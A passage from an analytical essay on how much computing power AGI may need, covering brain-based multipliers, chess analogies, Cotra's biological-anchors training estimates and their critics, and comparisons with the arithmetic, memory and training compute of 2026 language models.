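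Commenters on *Brain Efficiency* objected that energy is too cheap to matter. Cannell had estimated that powering and cooling one human-level agent would cost about $2,000 a year, far less than a salary. Byrnes made the same point, noting that a machine using 1,000 times as much power as the brain would cost about $2 an hour to run. Cannell agreed that a thousandfold disadvantage would not prevent AGI. He cares about efficiency largely because it limits what happens after AGI is built. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he argues against the idea that an AGI could become orders of magnitude more intelligent within hours or days.

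Others think today's kind of hardware is altogether unsuitable. Mishra (2026), in *The Dimensionality Gap*, calculates that emulating a brain on conventional chips would take more than 10^15 bytes per second of memory bandwidth and about 6 megawatts. But 125 B200 cards can together fetch 10^15 bytes per second, and 6 megawatts cost about $600 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. That is too expensive for most jobs, but a large company could afford it. Mishra doesn't claim that emulating a brain would be sufficient for AGI, and the calculation is little evidence about an AGI that works differently from a brain.

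*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023) estimates that an even larger improvement is needed, with hardware and software together beating the present cost of computation, the brain's efficiency, or both, by at least five orders of magnitude. One commenter replied that AI would probably transform the world long before it learned as quickly as people do. A multiplier based on matching every human ability can therefore be too high for estimating when AI will become economically important.

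Forecasters on Metaculus also give a high estimate. Aguirre (2019), in *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, asked how much computing power a machine would need to think at human speed. The question covers brain emulations, AIs that pass a strong Turing test (a long or demanding test of whether judges can tell the machine from a person), and other systems that match humans. Byrnes reported a median of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s from 108 forecasters in January 2023, for a system five years after the first demonstration. By about 2025 the median had fallen to 9.9 × 10^16 FLOP/s, with 127 forecasters.

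That is still 100 times Carlsmith's figure, but the forecast is extremely uncertain. In late 2024, Metaculus showed a median of 1.1 × 10^17, with the middle half of the distribution between 3.6 × 10^14 and 3.1 × 10^19. A commenter in an earlier discussion, *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, cited the wide spread to criticise an estimate of 10^21 as overconfident. The commenter added that the brain had to run on 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, which may explain many of its peculiarities.

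Byrnes suspects that the forecasters assume no important improvements in algorithms. He also notes that their bar for AGI is much lower than his. A lower bar can go with a higher hardware estimate, because a huge language model might pass a Turing test by brute force, while an AI that invents new science might need a better algorithm that happens to run on less hardware.

| Guess | FLOP/s for one copy | Multiplier on 10^15 |
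|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 286 programmed by a superintelligence | about 2 × 10^6 | 2 × 10^-9 |
| Yudkowsky, 1995 home computer | about 10^8 | 10^-7 |
| Christiano, crow-sized mind built for science | about 2 × 10^13 | 1/50 |
| Byrnes, one gaming card | at most 10^14 | at most 1/10 |
| Cannell, brain-like network | about 10^14 | 1/10 |
| Metaculus median, about 2025 | 10^17 | 100 |

Cannell's multiplier looks low here only because he estimates the brain at about 10^14 FLOP/s. Relative to that figure, his multiplier is 1. Anyone who borrows a multiplier should therefore also use its author's brain estimate. Cannell and Byrnes nearly agree on how much arithmetic an AGI needs and differ mainly on how much memory it needs.

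### Whether science is like chess

Chess is the best evidence for a very low multiplier. Depending on the estimate, a program needs 7 × 10^7 to 2.4 × 10^9 instructions per second to play at Kasparov's level, which is between a 15-millionth and a 400,000th of 10^15. People once thought that chess drew on all of a player's intelligence, and they may be making the same mistake about science.

If brains were as inefficient at science as they are at chess, an AI could do a scientist's work on the same computer it would need to play chess like a champion. At the low end of the range, that is a home computer from the mid-1990s, the machine Yudkowsky named. His guess is therefore roughly what one gets by assuming that brains are as inefficient at all thought as they are at chess.

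There are good reasons not to extrapolate from chess to AGI. Chess has fixed rules, and a few dozen bytes describe a position. A program can work out exactly what position a move leads to, and it learns for certain who won. A scientist doesn't know the rules in advance, needs wide knowledge, and may wait months for the result of an experiment. General work also involves learning on the job. Byrnes thinks that people outperform AI most clearly when they have to figure out how to do a task, which a chess program never has to do.

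Chess programs can also gain experience easily by playing against themselves. By Cannell's figures, AlphaZero needed about 4 million games to match human champions: 100,000 updates with 4,000 positions each make 400 million positions, and he assumes 100 positions per game. He mistakenly states the total as 4 million positions, and so estimates only 40,000 games, about as many as a Go professional plays in ten years. A program that learns this slowly can still master a board game because a computer can play millions of games in a day, but it could not run millions of laboratory experiments.

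Evolution's indifference to science is also only part of the story. It did select for seeing, handling objects, predicting what other people will do and learning from them, and it produced language. Scientists use these abilities constantly, while a chess engine needs none of them. Even if software can do most of the work of science a million times more cheaply than the brain, the remainder may determine the total. Suppose that it saves nothing on some "hard" share of the work:

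multiplier = hard share + (1 − hard share) ÷ 1,000,000

The multiplier is 0.1 with a hard share of 10 per cent and 0.01 with a hard share of 1 per cent. A multiplier near one millionth requires almost every part of the work to be as easy for computers as chess. Nobody has measured these shares, but the formula shows why a very large saving on one task is weak evidence about a job with many parts.

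The history of chess also shows that it takes time to reduce the computing power a task needs. Deep Blue needed the equivalent of 3 to 8 × 10^12 instructions per second in 1997, about 1/330 to 1/125 of 10^15. The far lower figures come from software written about two decades later. Someone using chess in 1997 to estimate the first AGI's hardware should have chosen a multiplier closer to 1/100 than to one millionth.

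Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it far stronger took little more. He expects the same of a brain-like AGI, which would also have to build up its understanding from scratch. If so, the hardware estimate may not change much whether the target is a skilled human or von Neumann. The analogy depends on the AGI finding enough to learn from once it has surpassed its teachers, which is easy in a game but may be slow in a laboratory.

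### Whether the brain is any guide

Yudkowsky rejects the use of any multiplier. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) opens with an imaginary conversation in 1988 with Moravec, who had just projected strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky objects that brains and AI programs use computing power so differently that we can't infer how much one needs from how much the other uses. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains the objection with the brain's power consumption. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that an AGI must also use 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can power a 20-watt computer. Yudkowsky sees no better reason to expect the two to match in operations per second.

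This is a strong objection to a multiplier of exactly 1, and to reading a date off a chart of computer speeds. It is a weaker objection to using the brain as an upper limit. Watts measure the power a machine consumes, and 20 watts of electronics may do far less useful work than 20 watts of nerve tissue. A mechanistic estimate in FLOP/s is an attempt to count the operations per second that would be enough for a computer to do the brain's work, so it can still serve as an upper limit.

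According to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), most of the disputed assumptions in Cotra's brain-based forecast have held up, including the importance of scale. But the forecast's central date for AGI, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, uses an analogy with flight to argue that the brain's intricacy is almost no evidence that AGI will be hard to build. Evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would serve people just as well. Aeroplanes cross the Atlantic much faster than birds, and their builders never had to match a bird's energy efficiency. Kokotajlo still considers the brain's computing power, together with the length of a human life, a reasonable rough guide to what AGI needs. In the debate about Yudkowsky's essay, he treated brain-based estimates as a soft upper limit that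 is probably too high.

However, the analogy doesn't favour a low multiplier, because early aeroplanes made up for crude design with powerful engines, and the first AGI could make up for crude software with a lot of hardware. Kokotajlo believes that a laptop could in principle run an AGI if someone knew how, but he thinks the first one is more likely to come from scaling up models on massive supercomputers.

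## From running a system to training it

Training a system means running it on a vast amount of experience, so a training estimate needs one more quantity than a running estimate:

training compute = running compute × seconds of experience

The backward passes used to adjust the parameters roughly triple the total, which matters little at this level of precision. An estimate of the brain's speed gives the compute needed to run the system, but the amount of experience needed to train it requires a separate and far less certain estimate. Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed covers four orders of magnitude, while guesses about training compute that all put the brain at 10^15 FLOP/s cover seventeen, from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP.

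Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made six such guesses for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She pictured a system that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, either by doing a wide range of jobs or by speeding up research. She asked how much compute it would take to train one with the algorithms of 2020, if researchers had a few years to adapt them. She accounted separately for better algorithms, which would need less compute.

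### One lifetime

The lowest guess assumes that an AI can learn as efficiently as a child. A person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Cotra thought an AI would need more, and "somewhat arbitrarily" set the median a thousand times higher, at 10^27. GPT-3 read about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text and was still far from transformative. Babies may also be born with useful knowledge about faces, objects and language, which a program would have to learn or researchers would have to build in. Finally, in one comparison, human technologies seemed to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts.

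Cotra then ruled out amounts of compute that companies had already tried. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, took about 10^23 FLOP and $1 million to train. If a little more than that were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it. She therefore assigned zero probability to totals below 10^23 FLOP and lowered the probability of totals between 10^23 and 10^27, which raised her median estimate to 10^28 FLOP.

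This is a good argument against the idea that the methods of 2020 could learn like a child. It has little force against Byrnes's view, because he expects AGI to come from an algorithm nobody has invented yet. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, he also considers the time and money needed to optimise such an algorithm, adapt it to fast hardware and scale it up.

### All of evolution

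The highest guess counts the computation in every nervous system since the first animals with neurons, some 600 million years ago. Cotra rounded this to 10^16 seconds. She took the average ancestor to be about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, and assumed that 10^21 of them were alive at any time:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s

10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The figure for one nematode agrees with the mechanistic method's estimate of about 2 × 10^4 FLOP/s for the 7,500 synapses of *C. elegans*. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the evolution total as 10^45, but Cotra's figure is 10^41.

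### Brain-sized networks

Cotra relied most on three guesses that combine the brain's computing speed with the way artificial networks learn. They start from 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expected 2020 designs to be somewhat less efficient.

The next step converts speed into parameters. Most networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run. To keep up with human speech and reactions, a network has to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second, so it does 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. Cotra chose about 30, somewhat above the middle of this range on a logarithmic scale, since researchers would try to keep the number of parameters down:

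10^16 FLOP/s ÷ 30 = 3 × 10^14 parameters

This is within the range of synapse counts for a human brain. The number of parameters then determines how many training examples the network needs. Cotra extrapolated from existing networks, and one version of her rule is:

examples = 1,700 × parameters^0.8

For 3 × 10^14 parameters, this gives 6.5 × 10^14 examples, or about two per parameter.

Finally, each example has a length, which Cotra calls the effective horizon. It is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse. When a language model predicts the next word, it finds out at once whether it was right. A network that learns to run a company might have to wait years. The total is:

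training compute = FLOP/s × horizon in seconds × number of examples

Each second of horizon therefore adds 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP. Cotra considered horizons from one second to 32 years plausible and divided this range into three parts.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 17 minutes to 12 days | 12 days to 32 years |
| Middle value | 32 seconds | 9 hours | 1 year |
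| Training FLOP from the middle values above | 2 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^35 | 2 × 10^38 |
| Cotra's median | 10^31 | 3 × 10^34 | 10^38 |

Her medians are lower because she combined whole probability distributions, and multiplying the middle values only approximates that. The difference is a factor of 2 to 20, which is small compared with the factor of a million between the middle of the short horizon range and the middle of the long one.

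The main reason to expect a long horizon is that transformative AI would have to pick up new skills as efficiently as people do. Cotra doubted that researchers could write such a learning method by hand. They would have to train a network to learn well. Evolution needed whole lifetimes to select animals that learned well, so the horizon for this ability could be months or years.

But there are several ways to shorten the horizon. A teacher can reward a sensible step without waiting for the final result. A model can build a long argument from short steps that it has practised separately. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the game *Dota*, for example, played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasted about 20.

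When training mixes short and long examples, a few long ones can account for most of the computation. If 99 per cent of the examples last a second and 1 per cent last a year, the average is nearly four days, well inside the medium range. Such an estimate therefore depends heavily on the share of lessons that can be learned only slowly, which nobody had measured when Cotra wrote.

### The genome as a parameter count

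For her remaining guess, Cotra replaced the 3 × 10^14 parameters with 7.5 × 10^8, one for each byte of the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes. She reasoned that evolution selected among compact genomes that build large brains, and that researchers might do the same. She kept the speed of 10^16 FLOP/s and assumed horizons of 1 to 32 years, because selection acts on a genome over a generation. Her median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

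Such a network would be very unusual because it would do over 10 million FLOP per parameter per second, compared with at most 1,000 for an ordinary network. Cotra doubted that researchers could design one soon. She found the genome more useful as a hint about how many slow lessons an ordinary network has to learn.

She also tested the idea on an easier problem, training a network to learn new video games as quickly as a person. She assumed 10^11 FLOP/s, a horizon of one hour and a price of $1 per 10^17 FLOP. With 3 × 10^9 parameters, her rule for ordinary networks gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million, so it was unsurprising that nobody had done it. (Her written formula has 10^11 in place of the parameter count, but her answer requires 3 × 10^9.) With a genome's worth of parameters, the estimated cost was only $2.25 million, so she took the lack of such models as substantial evidence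 against the genome guess.

However, she calculated the cheaper figure using only one example per parameter. Her rule gives about 28 examples per parameter for a network of that size, which raises the cost to about $77 million. Companies had much less reason to spend that much on a program that learns video games, so the absence of such models is weak evidence.

### Cotra's weights and date

Cotra gave each guess a probability and left 10 per cent for the possibility that all were too low. The last column shows how long the 100,000 B200 cards described earlier would take at peak speed, using 2020 algorithms.

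| Guess | Median FLOP | Weight | Time on 100,000 B200 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime, adjusted | 10^28 | 5% | 1.6 years |
| Network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 1,600 years |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 500,000 years |
| Network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 5 million years |
| Network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 16 billion years |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 16 trillion years |

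To turn these amounts into a date, Cotra estimated when someone could afford them. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, she assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. The result was an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

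### Testing the evolution figure

The evolution estimate depends mainly on how many nematodes there were. Food and space determined how many worms lived at once, so that number has little to do with how hard it is to produce a human mind. Cotra thought that these populations were far larger than an efficient search would need, and that researchers could test for intelligence much more directly than natural selection did. She kept the high figure partly to offset what she had left out, such as the computation in cells that existed before neurons.

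Cotra also doesn't mention insects in her calculation. A fruit fly's brain has roughly 7,000 to 17,000 times as many synapses as a nematode, depending on which synapses are counted. If computing scales with synapses, about 10^17 insects with similar brains would do as much computing as all the nematodes. If more insects than that were alive during much of animal history, the total for all animals is higher than her estimate.

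In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) pointed out another omission. Animals evolved in a world that a program repeating evolution would also have to simulate. One reply suggested that a long series of fairly simple games might be enough. Another commenter pointed out that 10^25 FLOP/s could give each of ten billion human-sized creatures its own powerful graphics card, which could draw nearly photorealistic surroundings.

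That works for animals with large brains, whose surroundings take less computation to simulate than their brains do. It is much less convincing for nematodes, because doubling Cotra's total would provide only 10,000 operations per second to simulate the soil, food and neighbours around each worm. If a useful environment needed a hundred times that much computation, the total would rise to 10^43.

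The energy that Earth receives from the Sun gives an independent check. An earlier estimate converted this energy into FLOP at Landauer's limit, but real animals are far less efficient. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, instead used the brain's efficiency and got an upper bound of 6 × 10^40 FLOP. With the whole body's efficiency, they got 2 × 10^40. Both are slightly below Cotra's 10^41.

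These bounds also depend on how much of the energy reaches animals. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. If brains had used all of it for 10^16 seconds, at 10^15 FLOP/s for every 20 watts, they would have performed nearly 10^47 FLOP. A bound of 6 × 10^40 therefore corresponds to brains using about one joule of sunlight in 1.5 million. In any case, reducing a guess by a factor of two to five hardly matters when it is 13 orders of magnitude above the adjusted lifetime figure.

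Existing programs are the best evidence that evolution is a poor guide to how much computation training is likely to need. AlphaStar learned to play a difficult strategy game, and its whole training took as much computation as a hundredth of a second of evolution by Cotra's count. The evolution figure is more useful as a loose upper limit. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, similarly defends the whole method as a way of setting limits in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, published on Cold Takes. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms but still thinks the guesses narrow the range of plausible dates.

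### Why people are so cheap to train

Brains and language models give very different ratios of training compute to running compute. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes notes that raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work. Karnofsky puts the same ratio for AI at several hundred million, a figure Byrnes thinks was extrapolated from language models.

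Most of that number comes from the extrapolation. GPT-3's training on 300 billion tokens took as much computation as running it for about 9,000 years at one token every 0.3 seconds. By Cotra's rule, a brain-sized network needs 6.5 × 10^14 examples. At 32 seconds each, the middle of the short range, these add up to 660 million years of experience. The ratio therefore results largely from assuming that the network is as large as a brain and that it learns like GPT-3.

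Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, gives the explanation mentioned earlier, that people die long before a brain-sized network should ideally stop training. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that a language model makes the best use of its training compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses is one parameter, the brain should ideally train on 2 × 10^15 tokens, which would take 19 million years at one token every 0.3 seconds.

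Byrnes doubts that this is the main reason, partly because he thinks the brain's capacity is much smaller than its synapse count suggests. But a smaller capacity can't explain the gap alone. At 2 bits per parameter, his limits of 10 to 100 gigabytes correspond to 4 × 10^10 to 4 × 10^11 parameters, for which the same rule gives about 8,000 to 80,000 years, while a person becomes an engineer in 20. The learning algorithm, or the head start from evolution, has to account for most of the rest.

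If AGI had a ratio of 20, training it would be almost as easy as running it. At Byrnes's 10^14 FLOP/s, 20 years of experience would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP. About 240 gaming cards could do that in a month if the work could be divided among them. Byrnes thinks the difficulty of training matters less for regulation than it seems, because even if only a few companies could train an AGI from scratch, he expects its parameters to leak sooner or later, and many people could then afford to modify it.

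### What went wrong with the date

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander blames Cotra's late date on the growth rates in her model more than on its biological guesses. The key quantity is effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra had implicitly assumed that it would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7, according to the 2025 review by John Crox that Alexander relies on, which used Epoch AI's measurements.

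Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Cotra expected them to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the measured figure was 3. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. That is an efficiency gain of 1.7 times a year, but she lowered it because she thought progress on a transformative system would be slower. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy, old ones. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

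Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Cotra's medium-horizon median estimate of 3 × 10^34 FLOP is about 100 billion times as much.

| Growth of effective compute per year | Year it reaches 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times, from Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 | 2048 |
| 3.6 times | 2040 |
| 10.7 times | 2031 |

Crox found a similar result with a later version of the model. Tom Davidson extended the model for Open Philanthropy in 2023 to include the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With Epoch AI's growth rates, Davidson's version gives 2030.

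Cotra's figures are based on the algorithms of 2020, so comparing them with a later training run requires an adjustment for algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve threefold every year, they become 59,000 times as efficient in a decade. A run of 5 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 would then be equivalent to a run of 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

### Whether the requirement was wrong too

A critic of Alexander's account replied that estimating how much compute AGI needs is the hard part and Cotra got it seriously wrong. The critic also objected to averaging the guesses. Averaging makes sense when several methods measure the same thing with different errors, or when each possibility is credible. But if a method involves counting nematodes, it may be unsound in general, which would make its more ordinary-looking results suspect too. Yudkowsky similarly complained that we can learn nothing about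 an AI's operations from the brain's.

Alexander answers that the extreme guesses hardly affect the result, and the weights support this. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome guesses together carry 35 per cent of the weight, and the medium-horizon guess brings the total to 65 per cent, so the median falls near the medium-horizon figure. Removing the nematodes would barely move it. This answers the silliest objection to the forecast, but it also means that averaging the guesses adds little evidence. The date depends on the growth rates and on one guess about a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours or days.

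The growth measurements show a large error in Cotra's model, which would have made its date too late even if the compute requirement was right. They can't show that the requirement was right, because the date depends on both the requirement and the speed of growth. AGI had not arrived when Alexander wrote, so he checks the corrected date, 2030, against other people's forecasts. The critic's argument shows that Cotra's spread of guesses doesn't prove the estimate is reliable, but it doesn't establish whether 3 × 10^34 is too high or too low. Establishing that would require a system that meets Cotra's bar and a count of the compute used to train it.

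Faster growth also means that errors in the estimated requirement change the forecast date less. If the true requirement is a thousand times lower than Cotra's estimate, the date moves seven or eight years earlier at her growth rate of 2.5 times a year, but only three years earlier at 10.7 times a year.

In Cotra's model, the horizon is the length of a training example, and the trained model may be able to do much longer tasks. Alexander seems to misread this when he rules out short horizons because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, without being AGI. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word and could then do a day's work would be evidence for short horizons.

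The two sides also disagree about models that spend more computation on each answer, which became important around 2024. The critic sees them as the kind of new paradigm that Yudkowsky predicted, while Alexander thinks the change was too small to count as one. Cotra's model leaves out this extra computation because it measures only training. If a model can gain ability by thinking longer, the same system might reach her required level of ability with less training compute and more running compute.

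She also spread her estimate of the training requirement over many orders of magnitude but used single values for growth in efficiency and the fall in prices. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, pointed out that this made the forecast overconfident. It gave less than a 10 per cent chance of arrival by the date most forecasters now consider likely.

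### Cotra's later view

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI to 2040 (*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*). In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she gave it a 15 per cent chance by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. She expected it sooner because she had lowered her threshold for what counts as transformative, come to think that training on short horizons might be enough, and seen faster progress than she expected. The first two changes reduce the compute needed, so she no longer fully accepted her original requirement, and faster algorithms were only part of the reason for her earlier date.

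However, a comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* noted that she had not included the Chinchilla result, which calls for 20 examples per parameter. At that ratio, a network with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs 6 × 10^15 examples, nine times as many as her formula gives.

By 2026 Cotra was working at METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. That January, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research within the year, and a 5 per cent chance that it would surpass top human experts across the board. A month later, she wrote in the blog's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

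Other forecasters still use effective compute but don't base their estimates on the brain. The model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It uses METR's measurements of existing systems to estimate the effective compute required to reach that point, so it needs no figure for the brain's speed or for how long a brain takes to learn.

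## Checking the estimates against existing AI systems

The language models of 2026 write software, do research and prove theorems, so they test the brain estimates more directly than insects or chess programs do. Companies don't publish the sizes of many of the strongest models. The best figures are therefore for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and only outsiders' guesses are available for the rest.

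### Arithmetic at human speed

Most large open-weight models split their parameters into many blocks and use only a few for each token. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.78 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion per token, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. At two FLOP per active parameter, one token takes 2.1 × 10^11 FLOP.

The computer scientist Boaz, in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, puts ordinary speech at 150 words or 200 tokens a minute, which is 3.3 tokens per second. At that pace Kimi K3 needs:

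2 × 1.04 × 10^11 parameters × 3.3 tokens per second = 7 × 10^11 FLOP/s

Reading at 250 words a minute, or 5.6 tokens per second, takes 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The table repeats the calculation for other models. The DeepSeek R1 figures come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), and those for Kimi K2 and K2-Horizon come from the developers' reports, *Kimi K2* (2025) and *K2-Horizon* (2026). The last row, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, is a guess by a commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*.

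| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP/s at speaking pace | FLOP/s at reading pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 1.2 × 10^12 | 1.9 × 10^12 |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 2.5 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^11 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 2.1 × 10^11 | 3.6 × 10^11 |
| K2-Horizon (2026) | 375 billion | 23 billion | 1.5 × 10^11 | 2.6 × 10^11 |
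| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.3 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^11 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 7 × 10^11 | 1.2 × 10^12 |
| Claude Mythos (a guess) | 10 trillion | 800 billion | 5 × 10^12 | 9 × 10^12 |

Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but does 40 per cent less arithmetic per token. Every figure in the table is below 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. Kimi K3, generating text at speaking pace, uses less than a thousandth of his preferred estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s.

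These figures are somewhat too low. They leave out the computation needed to look back over earlier text, which grows with the text's length. They are also based on a model writing only what a person would say aloud, whereas current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* lists Kimi K3's output speed as 32.9, apparently in tokens per second. Running at that speed takes 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s. In 2022 Boaz allowed 10^5 to 10^6 tokens per hour to simulate a worker, because the model has to write out its thoughts and may have to choose the best of many attempts. At those rates, Kimi K3 needs 6 × 10^12 to 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and the upper figure is within Carlsmith's range.

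Boaz expected this to cost $10 to $100 an hour for every trillion parameters, or $28 to $280 for a model of Kimi K3's size. At K3's listed price of $15 per million output tokens, it costs $1.50 to $15, plus a charge for the text the model reads.

The evidence is mixed on how well the open-weight models represent the best systems. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents on realistic tasks, Kimi reports 65.7 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with extra training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 per cent. But a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions with real users placed K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and 13th overall, according to the Chinese technology reporter 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

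The guess about Claude Mythos is based on the memory of the chips it probably runs on. It assumes that one parameter in 12 is active, and another commenter asked why closed models would activate such a large share when open ones activate far less. If Mythos were as sparse as Kimi K3, it would have about 370 billion active parameters, which would roughly halve its FLOP/s. Even with 10 trillion parameters, Mythos would have a tenth as many parameters as the human brain has synapses, if the brain has 10^14. Kimi K3 has a 36th as many parameters as the human brain has synapses, which is still more than a mouse brain has and equals 2,800 beepower.

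### Memory and power for one copy

Kimi K3 confirms that memory can be a much tighter limit than arithmetic. Running it at speaking pace would use less than 1 per cent of an RTX 4090's computing speed. Its active parameters take up 52 gigabytes when stored at four bits each, and reading them 3.3 times per second takes about 170 gigabytes per second, a sixth of the card's memory bandwidth. But the next token may use different blocks of parameters, so all 2.8 trillion have to be kept in memory. They take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires 59 RTX 4090s or eight B200s.

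Those eight B200s have enough arithmetic for over 20,000 copies at speaking pace, at least on paper. This goes a long way towards explaining why AI needs data centres when a brain runs on 20 watts. Epoch AI puts the largest known AI data centre at the equivalent of 700,000 Nvidia H100 cards, with a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, so the arithmetic would be enough for a billion copies of Kimi K3 at speaking pace:

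7 × 10^20 FLOP/s ÷ 7 × 10^11 FLOP/s per copy = 10^9 copies

That is about one watt per copy at peak speed, ignoring the memory that each copy needs for its own text. If the data centre ran at 5 per cent of its peak speed, each copy would use about 20 watts, the same as a brain. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI's estimate of how many AI agents could soon exist worldwide. The upper bound was nearly 2 billion if they run on cheap models.

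### Training runs measured in lifetimes

Training compute passed the 10^24 FLOP of one human lifetime in 2022, when Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The same rule works for Kimi K2 with its active parameters:

6 × 3.2 × 10^10 parameters × 1.55 × 10^13 tokens = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

| Training run | FLOP | Lifetimes at 10^15 FLOP/s |
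|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2 (2025), main run only | 3 × 10^24 | 3 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | at most 10^26 | at most 100 |
| Grok 4 (2025), the largest known | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It estimates that Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. However, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI was putting more effort into post-training, the further training that follows the main run, and that market pressure left it little time to scale up post-training.

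The Claude figure comes from a December 2026 statement by Anthropic, relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic said that many of the models used considerably less than 10^26, and the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers "most" of the models, so the strongest could have used more. He guesses that one of these, Claude Fable 5.0, used 3 × 10^26.

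The methods of the 2020s clearly learn less efficiently than a child, because a model trained for three lifetimes is still very far from being three lifetimes wiser than a person. Cotra allowed for this when she raised her lifetime figure to 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they were 3^6, or about 700, times as efficient by 2026, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP that year was equivalent to 7 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Training has therefore passed her adjusted lifetime figure too, without making the economy grow ten times as fast. Her figure for a brain-sized network trained on short tasks is still over 100 times higher, and the one for medium tasks is 400,000 times higher. The medium-task figure is less likely to be needed given that systems already prove famous theorems, although theorem proving is much narrower than what Cotra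 had in mind.

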